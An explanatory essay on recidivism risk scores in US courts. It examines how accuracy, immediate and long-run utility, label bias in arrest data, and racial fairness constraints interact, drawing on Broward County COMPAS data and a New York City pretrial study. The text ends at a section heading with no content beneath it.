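# Accuracy and utility in recidivism risk scores: immediate benefits and long-run goals such as racial justice

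## Risk scores, accuracy and what a court wants from them

A recidivism risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, or to miss a court date, within a set period. Recidivism means reoffending, but the data behind the scores nearly always record new arrests or convictions instead. Most tools simply add up points for facts such as age, current charge and past convictions, then convert the total to a short scale. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify only one working system built on modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

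Officials use risk scores at three main points in a criminal case. Soon after an arrest, a judge may consult one when deciding whether to release the defendant until trial, and on what conditions. After a conviction, the sentencing judge may see an estimate of the person's chance of reoffending. Later, a parole board or prison agency may consult a score when deciding whom to release early. Prediction carries more weight before trial than at sentencing, because the law still presumes the defendant innocent and little besides the risk of crime or flight can justify detention. Sentencing judges also weigh retribution and deterrence, so even a perfect forecast would settle only part of their decision.

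The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the most common modern pretrial tool. A national project called Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) publishes its factors and weights. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the tool uses nine factors covering age, the current charge, criminal history and past failures to appear. It estimates the likelihood of a missed court hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. The first two scores run from 1 to 6, while the violence score is converted to a flag that is either present or absent. Each locality writes its own table matching scores to release conditions, and judges may depart from it. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide, and APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists well over a hundred other counties and cities. APPR presents the tool alongside a Supreme Court holding that "liberty is the norm" and detention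 before trial the exception, which suggests that a court wants more from a score than correct forecasts.

### Three senses of accuracy

*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) examined 10,872 felony cases from two of New Mexico's judicial districts. About 24% of the defendants missed court, 20% had a new arrest or charge, and 6% had a violent one. These figures are base rates, the share of a population for whom the predicted outcome occurs. Among defendants with the lowest score for missing court, 10% missed it, compared with just over half of those with the highest score.

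Whether that makes the PSA accurate depends on what "accurate" means. In the simplest sense, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Calculating it requires a threshold to turn each score into a yes-or-no prediction. The threshold is the level of estimated risk at or above which the court detains a person or treats them more severely. A false positive is a person at or above the threshold who would not have offended, and a false negative is a person below it who would have.

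When an outcome is rare, an informative flag can have a lower share of correct predictions than a rule that never predicts the outcome. In New Mexico, 1,388 people received a violence flag, and 12.7% of them went on to commit a new violent offence, against 4.7% of the people without a flag. The flag was therefore informative, but read as a prediction of violence, it was right in only about 85% of cases. A rule that never flagged anybody would have been right in about 94%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a hypothetical example in which fewer than 5% of people reoffend, so a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate.

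Partly for this reason, researchers tend to report the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In New Mexico the AUC was 0.713 for missed court dates, 0.678 for new arrests and 0.584 for violence. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 across six pretrial tools.

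The AUC needs no threshold, but it still implies a judgement about the costs of errors. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, restate a result by the statistician David Hand. If a score's probabilities are right, the AUC amounts to an average of the cost of errors over many thresholds, with each threshold weighted by how often the score takes that value. The spread of scores in the data, rather than a decision by a court or legislature, therefore determines how bad a needless detention is taken to be relative to a missed crime.

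A score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever their race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use the word in a related sense, under which about 10% of the people given a 10% risk should reoffend. They note that very few validation studies report this kind of calibration. Neither sense guarantees that a score is informative. A model that gave every defendant the base rate of their own group would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish between members of the same group. Checking calibration by race also requires data on race, which Severson and colleagues lacked for 64.6% of their sample.

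### Immediate utility

None of these measures mentions what detention costs. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, wrote down the trade that a pretrial judge makes and called it immediate utility. Let X stand for everything the court can observe about a defendant, and d(X) for the chance that a given rule detains a person with those features. Let Y be 1 if the person would offend when released and 0 otherwise. Finally, let c be the harm of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented, somewhere between 0 and 1. Then

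u(d, c) = E[Y d(X) − c d(X)]

where E denotes the average over all defendants. The first term counts the crimes that detention prevents, and the second subtracts c for each person detained. A value of c = 0.2 means that one crime prevented justifies five detentions.

The best rule follows in one line. Write p(X) for the probability that Y = 1 given what the court can observe. Averaging over Y first gives

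u(d, c) = E[d(X) (p(X) − c)]

so that detaining a person adds p(X) − c to the total, which is a gain when the risk exceeds c and a loss when it falls short. A court therefore maximises immediate utility by detaining everyone whose risk is at least c and releasing everyone else. The threshold simply is the cost of detention. The formula makes some large simplifications. It treats all violent crimes as equally bad and every detention as equally costly (Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that one can relax both), and it credits detention with preventing the whole of the crime.

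The share of correct predictions turns out to be a special case. A rule is correct about a person if it detains someone who would offend or releases someone who would not. Writing d for d(X), the share correct is

E[Y d + (1 − Y)(1 − d)] = 1 − E[Y] + 2 E[Y d − d/2] = (1 − base rate) + 2 u(d, 1/2)

Because the base rate is the same whichever rule the court adopts, the share of correct predictions ranks rules just as immediate utility does at c = 1/2. Anyone who maximises that share is therefore treating the prevention of one crime as worth exactly two detentions, whether or not they realise it. Flores and colleagues prove an equivalent result and object to its implication in sentencing, where it treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. Someone might defend c = 1/2, but they would need to give reasons for it because it is a value judgement.

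In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 100 would offend if released. One rule releases everyone, while another detains 100 people, 30 of whom would have offended.

| Rule | Share of correct predictions | Immediate utility at c = 0.2 | Immediate utility at c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everyone | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Detain 100 people, 30 of whom would offend | 86% | 30 − 20 = +10 | 30 − 40 = −10 |

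The detention rule is right about 860 people in 1,000: the 30 it detains who would have offended and the 830 it releases who would not. It is less accurate than the other rule, but it is still the better one if c = 0.2, because it prevents 30 crimes and its detentions do as much harm as 20. If c = 0.4, it is the worse one. The two rules are equally good at c = 0.3, the share of detained people who would have offended, and more data on these defendants could not show whether the true value of c is above or below that.

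Better prediction can still increase immediate utility. Suppose an improved score allowed the court to detain 100 people of whom 40 would have offended. The share of correct predictions would rise from 86% to 88%, and immediate utility would rise by 10 at every value of c. When the number of detentions stays fixed, the two measures always move together. They can diverge only when a new rule changes how many people are detained, which is often what a court or legislature is trying to decide.

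Researchers have been slow to recognize this. Flores and colleagues used a language model to help review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the three, the share of correct predictions was the most common measure, used in more than half of the papers. For a court that can give a plausible range for c but not an exact value, they propose averaging the cost of errors over that range and comparing scores on that average. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, averages over the entire range from 0 to 1, and they derive a version that covers only part of it.

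### How rare violence limits a flag

The crimes that judges most want to prevent are uncommon, and this puts a ceiling on how much confidence a flag can support. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, worked the ceiling out. The argument needs two quantities. One is the hit rate, the share of flagged people who would in fact offend. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the tool is to flag a person who would offend than a person who would not. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a flag is right equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds of offending in the whole population. To reach a hit rate α when the base rate is π, a tool therefore needs

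likelihood ratio ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

For a flag to be right half the time at a base rate of 3%, its likelihood ratio must be 0.97/0.03, or about 32. The ratio must be 19 at a base rate of 5% and 99 at 1%. Pollanen puts the rate of violent rearrest before trial at 2% to 5% in most places, and the likelihood ratios of current tools at roughly 2 to 6.

The evidence for that last range is weaker than the mathematics. Pollanen computed one likelihood ratio directly, from public data on 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool. COMPAS flagged 39.6% of those who went on to violent recidivism and 9.2% of the others, a ratio of 4.3. The base rate was 17.3%, because the data use a broader definition of violence, and the hit rate was 47%. At a base rate of 3%, the same ratio would give a hit rate of 12%, or between eight and nine people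 detained for each violent offence prevented. The New Mexico figures fit the pattern well. They imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 for the PSA's violence flag, but a hit rate of one half would require a ratio of about 16.

Recalibration, the usual fix for a disappointing score, cannot help here. It rescales the scores so that predicted risks match observed rates, but it keeps people in the same order. The same people therefore fall above any given cut-off, and the likelihood ratio does not change. A higher cut-off can raise the ratio, but it flags very few people and misses most of those who would offend. The AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not change with the base rate. Pollanen estimates that an AUC of 0.70 can go with a hit rate of about 70% where half the population offends and about 10% where 3% does. The bound applies to any way of sorting people, including a judge's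 intuition, so it gives no reason to think that judges do better unaided.

Pollanen considers the strongest objection to be that the base rates come from people whom judges released. If judges detain the most dangerous defendants, the rate among all defendants is higher and the required ratio lower. Pollanen replies that this makes the analysis "more conservative", which seems backwards, because a higher true base rate would mean that the published requirement is too strict. A better reply is that doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% still leaves a required ratio of about 16, far above what current tools achieve. Pollanen also argues that if the detained really are much more dangerous, judges are already finding them without an algorithm. This is less persuasive for courts where judges have already been reading risk scores.

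The result's implications for decisions depend on c. Detaining a flagged group raises immediate utility whenever its hit rate exceeds c, so requiring a flag to be right half the time amounts to setting c = 1/2. Pollanen offers the 50% mark as an analogy with the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", and does not claim that detention law requires it. Someone who would accept ten detentions to prevent one violent crime could act on a flag with a 12% hit rate, but someone who would accept only five could not. Pollanen cites a cost-benefit argument by the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that the right threshold is well above 50%. If they are correct, hardly any flag for rare violence could justify detention on its own. The limit is much looser for common outcomes such as arrests of any kind, where base rates of 20% to 30% lower the required ratios to between about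 2 and 4.

### Arrests are not crimes

So far Y has stood for crime, but courts observe only arrests and convictions. An accurate score can therefore fail to lead to a good decision for three reasons. Accuracy can differ from immediate utility, as in the example of the 1,000 defendants. The recorded outcome can differ from the real one. And immediate utility can differ from long-run utility, which also includes the later effects of decisions on crime, work, families, communities and racial inequality.

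Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome differs from the real one more for one group than for another. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, showed that it can make a better predictor of arrest a worse predictor of crime. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and that neighbourhood has little influence on whether people offend. Offences are more likely to lead to arrest in the heavily policed area, so its resident has probably offended less in the past and will probably offend less in future, but is more likely to be arrested again. Including neighbourhood in a model improves its predictions of arrest, but gives this person the higher risk score even though the other is probably more likely to offend.

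Their general rule is to leave a factor out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with more arrests but less crime, or with fewer arrests but more crime. Crime, unlike arrests, can't be observed directly, so when they tested the rule on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, they used real rearrests and simulated offences. Whether neighbourhood belonged in the model depended on what they assumed about its link to crime.

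The direction of racial bias in arrest data can depend on the type of offence. There is good evidence that police enforce drug laws more heavily against Black people; Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study of drug deliveries. For violent crime, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, analysed about 3.5 million incidents known to police in 16 states. Police made an arrest in 36% of robberies with a White offender and 19% of those with a Black offender. For aggravated assault the figures were 62% and 44%, while for murder and rape the gaps were small. Much of the difference came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, where 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, 26% of those assaults led to an arrest, against 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city, the arrest rates for Black and White offenders were about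 equal. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that communities with good reason to distrust the police cooperate less. Their data cover only incidents with one offender and one victim, and exclude unreported crimes.

The usual checks can also miss label bias. A common test for racial bias compares people with similar arrest histories. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023), which uses data from Harris County, Texas, points out that if arrest rates per crime differ between groups, people with similar arrest histories have offended at different rates, so the test can make a tool look fairer than it is.

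Policing also affects what goes into a score. Pollanen models two groups that both offend at a rate of 3%, and a tool that counts ten risk markers such as past arrests. Among people who would not offend, each marker appears in 15% of one group and 35% of the other, only because police watch the second group more closely. The tool's hit rate is then 64% in the first group and 11% in the second. Pollanen chose the numbers for illustration, and the model assumes that surveillance adds no markers to the people who would offend. The size of the difference depends on these choices, but its direction depends on them less. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that missed court dates are a safer outcome to predict in this respect, because the court records them itself, regardless of where police patrol.

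### Later effects and the meanings of racial justice

Corbett-Davies and colleagues called their measure immediate because it leaves out the long-term and systemic effects of a decision. A person in jail may lose a job, and a child may lose the only adult at home. Detention may also change how often the person offends after release, as later evidence from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade bears out. If such effects attach to the person detained, the formula can hold them. Write h(X) for the net later harm of detaining someone with features X, in the same units as c. Then

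long-run utility = E[d(X) (p(X) − c − h(X))]

and the threshold becomes c + h(X), which differs from person to person. With c = 0.2, and a jail stay that leads on average to 0.1 additional crimes later on, the court should detain only at a risk of 30% or more. Where detention has later benefits, h(X) is negative and the threshold falls. A more accurate estimate of p(X) carries no information about h(X), and a court could perfect the one while knowing nothing of the other. Effects on neighbourhoods and on racial inequality are harder still to write down, since they may depend on how many people from the same place are in jail at once.

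Racial justice is one of the long-run goals that people most often want to add, but they mean different things by it. Some mean that two defendants with the same chance of offending should face the same decision, whatever their race. A single risk threshold for everyone meets this standard if the risk estimates are right. With label bias, it instead gives the same decision to defendants with the same risk of arrest, who may not have the same risk of offending.

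Others mean smaller racial gaps in detention. Statistical parity requires equal detention rates across racial groups. Predictive equality requires equal false positive rates, so that people who would not reoffend face the same chance of detention in each group. Both concern how detention is distributed across groups, so a court could satisfy either one while jailing many people.

Racial justice can also concern the total burden on groups that past discrimination has harmed: how many of their members are in jail, for how long, and with what damage to families and neighbourhoods. This burden can change differently from the gaps between groups. Suppose that a court with one threshold for all defendants detains 40 of every 100 Black defendants and 20 of every 100 White defendants, then raises the threshold so that it detains 15 and 5. The court treats equal risks equally under both thresholds.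 The number of Black defendants in jail has fallen by more than half, and the difference in detention rates has narrowed from 20 percentage points to 10. But the ratio of the Black detention rate to the White rate has risen from two to three.

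## Broward County, Florida: public safety against racial disparity

Much of the argument over whether racial equality in detention reduces public safety uses data from Broward County. Officials there score people at the jail with COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe (now Equivant) that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. Their article, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), reported that 61% of the people COMPAS marked as likely to reoffend were arrested again. Only 20% of those it marked as likely to commit a violent crime did so. The tool was wrong about Black and White defendants at roughly the same rate, but the errors differed. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice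 as likely as White defendants to be labelled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, White defendants were more often labelled low-risk.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) recounts Northpointe's answer that comparing error rates was the wrong test, and that a given score should instead correspond to the same chance of reoffending for both races. COMPAS did well by that standard, since 60% of White defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, soon proved that when base rates differ between groups, no score can meet that standard and also have equal error rates, except in trivial cases. The proofs did not establish how much a court would give up by choosing one test over the other.

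### Why equal rates need unequal thresholds

Corbett-Davies and colleagues treated this as a constrained optimisation problem. The court looks for the rule with the highest immediate utility (crimes prevented minus c for each person detained) among all rules that meet some condition of racial equality. The researchers considered statistical parity (equal detention rates), predictive equality (equal false positive rates) and a milder condition called conditional statistical parity. This last condition requires equal detention rates only among defendants who match on factors the court accepts as legitimate, such as the number of prior convictions.

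Here g is a defendant's racial group, L is the set of legitimate factors, and p(X) is again the defendant's risk. Their theorem gives the best rule under each condition.

| Condition | Detain when |
|---|---|
| None | p(X) ≥ c |
| Statistical parity | p(X) ≥ t(g) |
| Predictive equality | p(X) ≥ t(g), with different values of t |
| Conditional statistical parity | p(X) ≥ t(g, L) |

With no equality condition, the best rule is a single threshold, which follows from the formula for immediate utility. Each equality condition requires thresholds that depend on race, so the court will sometimes release one defendant and detain another who is no riskier. The theorem assumes that risk is spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 without clumps, which ensures that the thresholds exist and are unique.

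If a court satisfies statistical parity by detaining 30% of each group, it prevents the most crime by choosing the riskiest 30% of each. This sets a separate risk threshold for each group, which is higher in the group with more high-risk members. The same reasoning applies to conditional statistical parity if the court considers defendants with no prior convictions, those with one or two, and so on separately.

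Under predictive equality, the best rule sets a risk threshold within each group. Suppose a rule gives both groups the same false positive rate but does not follow a threshold within one of them. It then detains some people in that group while releasing others who are riskier. Say it detains ten people with a 10% risk, nine of whom would not offend, and releases eighteen people with a 50% risk, nine of whom would not offend. If the court detains the eighteen instead of the ten, the false positive rate stays the same, because the court still holds nine people who would not offend. The change prevents nine crimes instead of one and adds eight detentions, so immediate utility rises by 8 − 8c, which is positive because c is below 1. An exchange of this kind can improve any rule that lacks a threshold within some group.

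The thresholds for different groups could in principle be the same, but this is unlikely in practice, even if the groups have the same average risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two such groups, one of which had more high-risk people. Under a single threshold, that group had higher detention and false positive rates.

### The size of the trade-off

To measure the trade-off, the researchers took 3,377 Black and White defendants from ProPublica's files, all with a COMPAS score from within 30 days of their arrest, and left out ordinary traffic offences. They set Y to 1 for anyone arrested for a violent crime within two years. Because COMPAS scores are coarse and the company did not fit them to Broward specifically, the researchers trained their own logistic regression on every recorded fact except race. Its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS, and did not improve when they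 added race.

They then fixed the share of people detained at 30%, the proportion with a COMPAS score of 5 or more. Because every rule detains the same number of people, c drops out of the comparison, and the rules differ in immediate utility only through the crimes they prevent. They found the best thresholds on 70% of the data, measured the results on the rest, and averaged over 100 random splits.

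| Condition | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also has a drawback, because it detains 40% of Black defendants but only 18% of White defendants. Among defendants who are not later arrested for a violent crime, the rates are 32% and 14%. A larger share of Black defendants have high estimated risks, partly because they are more likely to have prior arrests, which strongly predict reoffending.

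The percentages in the table are relative, and absolute numbers are easier to judge. Corbett-Davies and Goel put the rate of violent rearrest in the Broward data at 21% for Black defendants and 12% for White defendants. Combined with the detention and false positive rates above, these figures imply that a single threshold would lead to roughly 63 violent rearrests among those released for every 1,000 defendants. A 9% increase would add five or six. To reach statistical parity, the court would release about 50 more Black defendants for every 1,000 defendants overall and detain about 50 more White defendants in their place. Each exchange would therefore add about 0.11 violent rearrests on average.

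### A cost in immediate utility only

The "cost of fairness" that Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured is a loss of immediate utility, which is all the theorem maximises. Long-run utility also subtracts h, the later harm from each detention. If h were the same for everybody, statistical parity would still lower utility by the equivalent of 0.11 crimes per exchange. But detaining a Black defendant might do more later harm than detaining the White defendant who would take their place, perhaps because so many people from the Black defendant's neighbourhood were already in jail. If the difference averaged more than 0.11 crimes, parity would raise long-run utility. The Broward data don't show whether it does, because they record arrests but not what happened to anyone's job, children or neighbourhood.

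Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that immediate utility may be a poor guide to how a rule turns out in the long run. In their example, a lender that favours minority applicants might eventually help to spread wealth more productively, by making up for past under-investment in their communities. They don't develop the example further, though other researchers have since modelled delayed effects in lending. The example applies only partly to bail, because a borrower who defaults mostly harms themselves and the lender, whereas a released defendant who commits a violent crime harms a third party.

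Corbett-Davies and Goel also describe cases where a single threshold is the wrong rule. Detention can harm some people more than others, so a policymaker might reasonably set a higher threshold for single parents than for defendants without children. They allow that detaining Black defendants might also do more social harm than detaining White defendants, which could justify thresholds that depend on race. Decisions can also interact, for instance if police and prosecutors respond to a new pretrial tool by changing whom they arrest and charge. Finally, a rule can change the population it applies to. In a hiring model they cite, separate thresholds encourage an under-represented group to invest in training, until they are no longer needed.

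These are good reasons to count consequences directly, but weaker reasons to require parity. The thresholds that equalise detention rates depend on how risk is distributed in each group, and they would match the thresholds that account properly for later harm only by coincidence.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that parity can hurt both groups. If c = 0.25, the best rule with equal false positive rates in Broward has a threshold of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for White defendants. (They print the two groups the other way round, apparently by mistake, since a lower threshold for Black defendants would widen the gap and they later describe White defendants as facing too strict a rule.) This rule jails White defendants with risks between 17% and 25%, although detaining them does more harm than good. It releases Black defendants with risks between 25% and 31%, although detaining them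 would prevent enough crime to justify the harm. Because most violent crime involves people who know each other, many of the victims would come from the defendants' own communities.

This argument is persuasive if 0.25 is the total harm of detention for both groups. If later harm raised that total to 0.31 for Black defendants, their higher threshold would be correct, and only the threshold for White defendants would be too low.

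### What parity and calibration can hide

A narrower gap in false positive rates does not necessarily mean better treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the risk estimates for Black defendants less accurate by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving them all the same average score. With a detention threshold of 25%, the false positive rates for Black and white defendants became equal once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. A court using these scores would detain Black defendants largely by chance rather than because they were especially dangerous.

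They also imagine prosecutors who start charging many more Black people with minor drug offences. The new defendants pose little risk of violence, so the court releases them before trial. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls, because the court now detains a smaller share of those who would not commit a violent crime. Yet the policy has increased the total burden on Black communities.

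Calibration does little to prevent discrimination either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an official who wants to release every White defendant while appearing neutral. Among both Black and White defendants, 20% reoffend. The official gives Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40% but gives every White defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated, and the official applies the same 30% threshold to everyone, but jails only Black defendants. Better prediction would help, because a score that also distinguished between White defendants would place some of them above the threshold.

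Better prediction can sometimes reduce detention without making the public less safe. In Broward, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, compared with more than 60% of the time for men with the same score. Women with a 7 were about as risky as men with a 5. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, a rule that took sex into account could detain fewer people, especially women, while preventing as much crime.

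A court can also reduce needless detention without race-specific thresholds, which would face demanding constitutional review. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest raising the threshold for everyone, so that fewer people of either race are jailed needlessly, or replacing jail with community supervision, so that each mistake does less harm.

### Faults in the Broward data

Computer scientists have made ProPublica's files a standard test for new fairness methods. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that the files suit this purpose badly. They object, among other things, that ProPublica followed people for two years, including the time after their cases had closed. Pretrial detention can prevent only the crimes that would have happened before the case ended, so counting two years of arrests exaggerates its benefit and makes the estimate of 0.11 crimes per exchange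 too high.

ProPublica also made an error in processing the files. It excluded people without a new arrest if it could not follow them for two years, but kept people with a new arrest even if it could not follow them that long. This inflated the recidivism rate. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, corrected the error and found a two-year rate of 36.2% for new arrests of any kind. Corbett-Davies and colleagues drew their own sample from the files, but the selection rule they describe has the same flaw. A person whose records covered only 18 months could enter the sample only if those records showed an arrest for violence. This would raise the rates of violent rearrest, but its effect on the estimated increases of 9%, 7% and 4% is harder to guess because they depend on how the two races compare.

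ProPublica also removed people who were in jail or prison. If these people tended to have higher scores, the files cover a narrower range of risk than a court faces, and tests of a score's accuracy on these data may be misleading.

### Whether biased arrests change the answer

Even complete and accurate arrest records measure crime imperfectly. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) discusses this problem. Bao and colleagues quote its author, Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that police there arrested Black men for trivial things all the time, so three past arrests showed only that a Black man had been living in the city. She recalled that the same record suggested a White man was "really bad news".

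Her example concerns the information that goes into a score. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a model can correct for this kind of bias if the outcome data are sound, because a model given each person's race will learn to put less weight on a Black defendant's past arrests. Label bias is harder to correct because the outcomes used to train the model are themselves wrong. Adding race did not improve predictions in Broward, but this is only mildly reassuring, because past arrests may be about equally informative for both races or the same bias may affect both past and new arrests.

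Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that the worry is smaller for violent crime than for minor offences. They cite a 2016 study in which Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp report that the racial make-up of people arrested for violence is in line with victims' accounts of their attackers and with surveys of self-reported offending. This supports the use of violent arrests in the 2017 analysis, though agreement in the totals could hide differences between places and between types of violence.

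Fogliato and colleagues found such differences for robbery and aggravated assault. If Broward followed the same pattern, its data would understate the risk of violence among Black defendants relative to White defendants, and correcting them would widen the racial gap under a single threshold. But Fogliato and colleagues caution that the apparent effect of race changes in strength and even direction with the sample of crimes, so their results are weak evidence about any particular county. If the bias ran in the other direction, a Black defendant's violent offence would have to be 1.75 times as likely to lead to an arrest as a White defendant's (21% divided by 12%) for both races in Broward to have offended equally often.

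Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, draw a stronger conclusion from label bias. They point out that a fairness constraint reduces accuracy at predicting rearrest, which is not the same as accuracy at predicting crime. If police arrest Black people too readily, and the constraint corrects for no more than this excess, then the constraint does not reduce public safety. The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the direction and size of the bias in the outcome being predicted. Some of their clearest evidence is about drugs, where Black people make up 29% of arrests but an estimated 12.5% of users, whereas the 2017 estimates count only violent arrests.

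They cite research that finds no higher rate of violent offending among Black people after adjusting for factors such as socioeconomic conditions and neighbourhood crime. This is relevant to why risks differ and what governments should do about it, but it does not show that the unadjusted risks are equal, and immediate utility depends on the unadjusted risks. They also estimate that COMPAS scores Black people 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. They write that they controlled for criminal history, but the variables they list for that dataset include no count of past arrests or convictions.

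To test the constraint itself, they trained a series of models, chose the one that came closest to statistical parity, and compared its predictions with the rearrest records of 1,244 people. Early in the article they define a "positive" prediction as high risk, but in the conclusion they describe a false positive as a high-risk person whom the model rates as low risk. Only the second usage fits their numbers. If "positive" meant rearrested, the rearrest rate would be 58% for Black people and 71% for everyone else, whereas taking it to mean not rearrested gives an overall rearrest rate of 35%, close to the 36.2% that Barenstein calculated.

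The table below gives the results of reading their figures this way. It also covers a second test, for equalised odds, which requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate each to match across races.

| Model | People rated high risk | Of these, rearrested | Rearrested people rated low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without constraint, first test | 300 | 210 | 231 |
| Close to statistical parity | 23 | 20 | 421 |
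| Without constraint, second test | 431 | 290 | 151 |
| Adjusted towards equalised odds | 219 | 180 | 261 |

The model that came close to statistical parity did so by rating 98% of people low risk, whatever their race. It missed 421 of the 441 people with a new arrest. The model adjusted towards equalised odds flagged about half as many people as the unconstrained model. Unlike the 2017 analysis, neither test holds the number of detentions fixed, so neither can show that parity would have little effect on public safety if a court wanted to detain as many people as before.

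The results do bear on how many people to detain. If a court detained everyone rated high risk, and any new arrest counted as one crime, the near-parity model would have higher immediate utility than the unconstrained one whenever c was above about 0.69. Many of these arrests were for minor offences, so a value that high is not absurd. But a court that accepted it could raise its single threshold to release more people, and would not need a parity constraint to justify doing so.

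## New York City: how far better prediction could serve several goals at once

The Broward estimates compare one hypothetical rule with another, so they measure the loss from requiring racial parity relative to the best rule a court could follow, which real courts do not follow. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) compared a statistical model with the actual decisions of judges in New York City. It concluded that judges leave so much room for improvement that better prediction could reduce missed court dates, jailing and racial disparity at the same time. The study is the strongest case that accuracy and utility increase together in pretrial decisions.

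### A model no more accurate than most

The researchers had records of about 1.46 million arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. They dropped cases that never needed a release decision, such as those that ended at the first hearing, which left 758,027 cases. Judges released 73.6% of these defendants. Of the people released, 15.2% missed a court date, and police arrested 25.8% again before the case ended.

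New York law lets judges consider only whether a defendant will come back to court, so the main model predicts missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues call this outcome "crime" for convenience, so the main reduction in crime they report is a reduction in missed court dates.

The model consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants by a series of yes-or-no questions, and boosting adds small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The inputs were age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The AUC was 0.707, within the range of 0.64 to 0.73 that reviewers found for ordinary pretrial tools.

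A model with an ordinary AUC can still produce large gains, because the benefit depends on how well judges already sort defendants by risk. Even a weak model could improve on judges who released people at random. The New York judges did better than chance but made some striking errors: of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, they released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released then missed court. The model's sophistication mattered less. Kleinberg and colleagues report that its gains were 25% larger than those from logistic regression, so that much older method would have delivered about four-fifths of the benefit.

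### Selective labels

Comparing a model with judges is hard because the judges' own decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics, because judges see things that the records leave out. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine judges who jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo. A model that learned only from the young defendants they release would underestimate the danger of releasing those with tattoos.

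The researchers avoided much of this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day. Among cases from the same courthouse, month and day of the week, defendants' recorded characteristics were not systematically related to the judge's leniency. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth's release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower.

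The researchers started with the people whom the most lenient judges released, all of whose outcomes are on record. They then simulated jailing some of these people, in order from highest predicted risk, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. They didn't have to guess at missing outcomes, because the simulation released no one whom a judge had jailed. Because the groups hear similar cases, the researchers could compare the remaining missed court dates with those in the stricter judges' caseloads.

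The second most lenient fifth of judges had 9.9% fewer missed court dates than the most lenient fifth by jailing an additional 6.6% of defendants. Jailing the same number of additional defendants in order of predicted risk would have cut missed dates by 20.1%. Jailing only an additional 2.8% in that order would have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction. Only a third of the stricter judges' additional detainees came from the riskiest 12% of defendants, though all of them could have.

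This is good evidence that judges misjudge risk rather than merely tolerate a lot of it. A tolerant judge who ranked defendants well would still jail the riskiest ones first. The main threat to the comparison is that the lenient judges might have been unusually good at spotting dangers missing from the records. The people they released would then be safer than other defendants with similar records, and a model trained only on those people would predict too few missed court dates among defendants released by stricter judges. When Kleinberg and colleagues trained such a model, its predictions for the stricter judges' caseloads were about right.

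### The simulated gains

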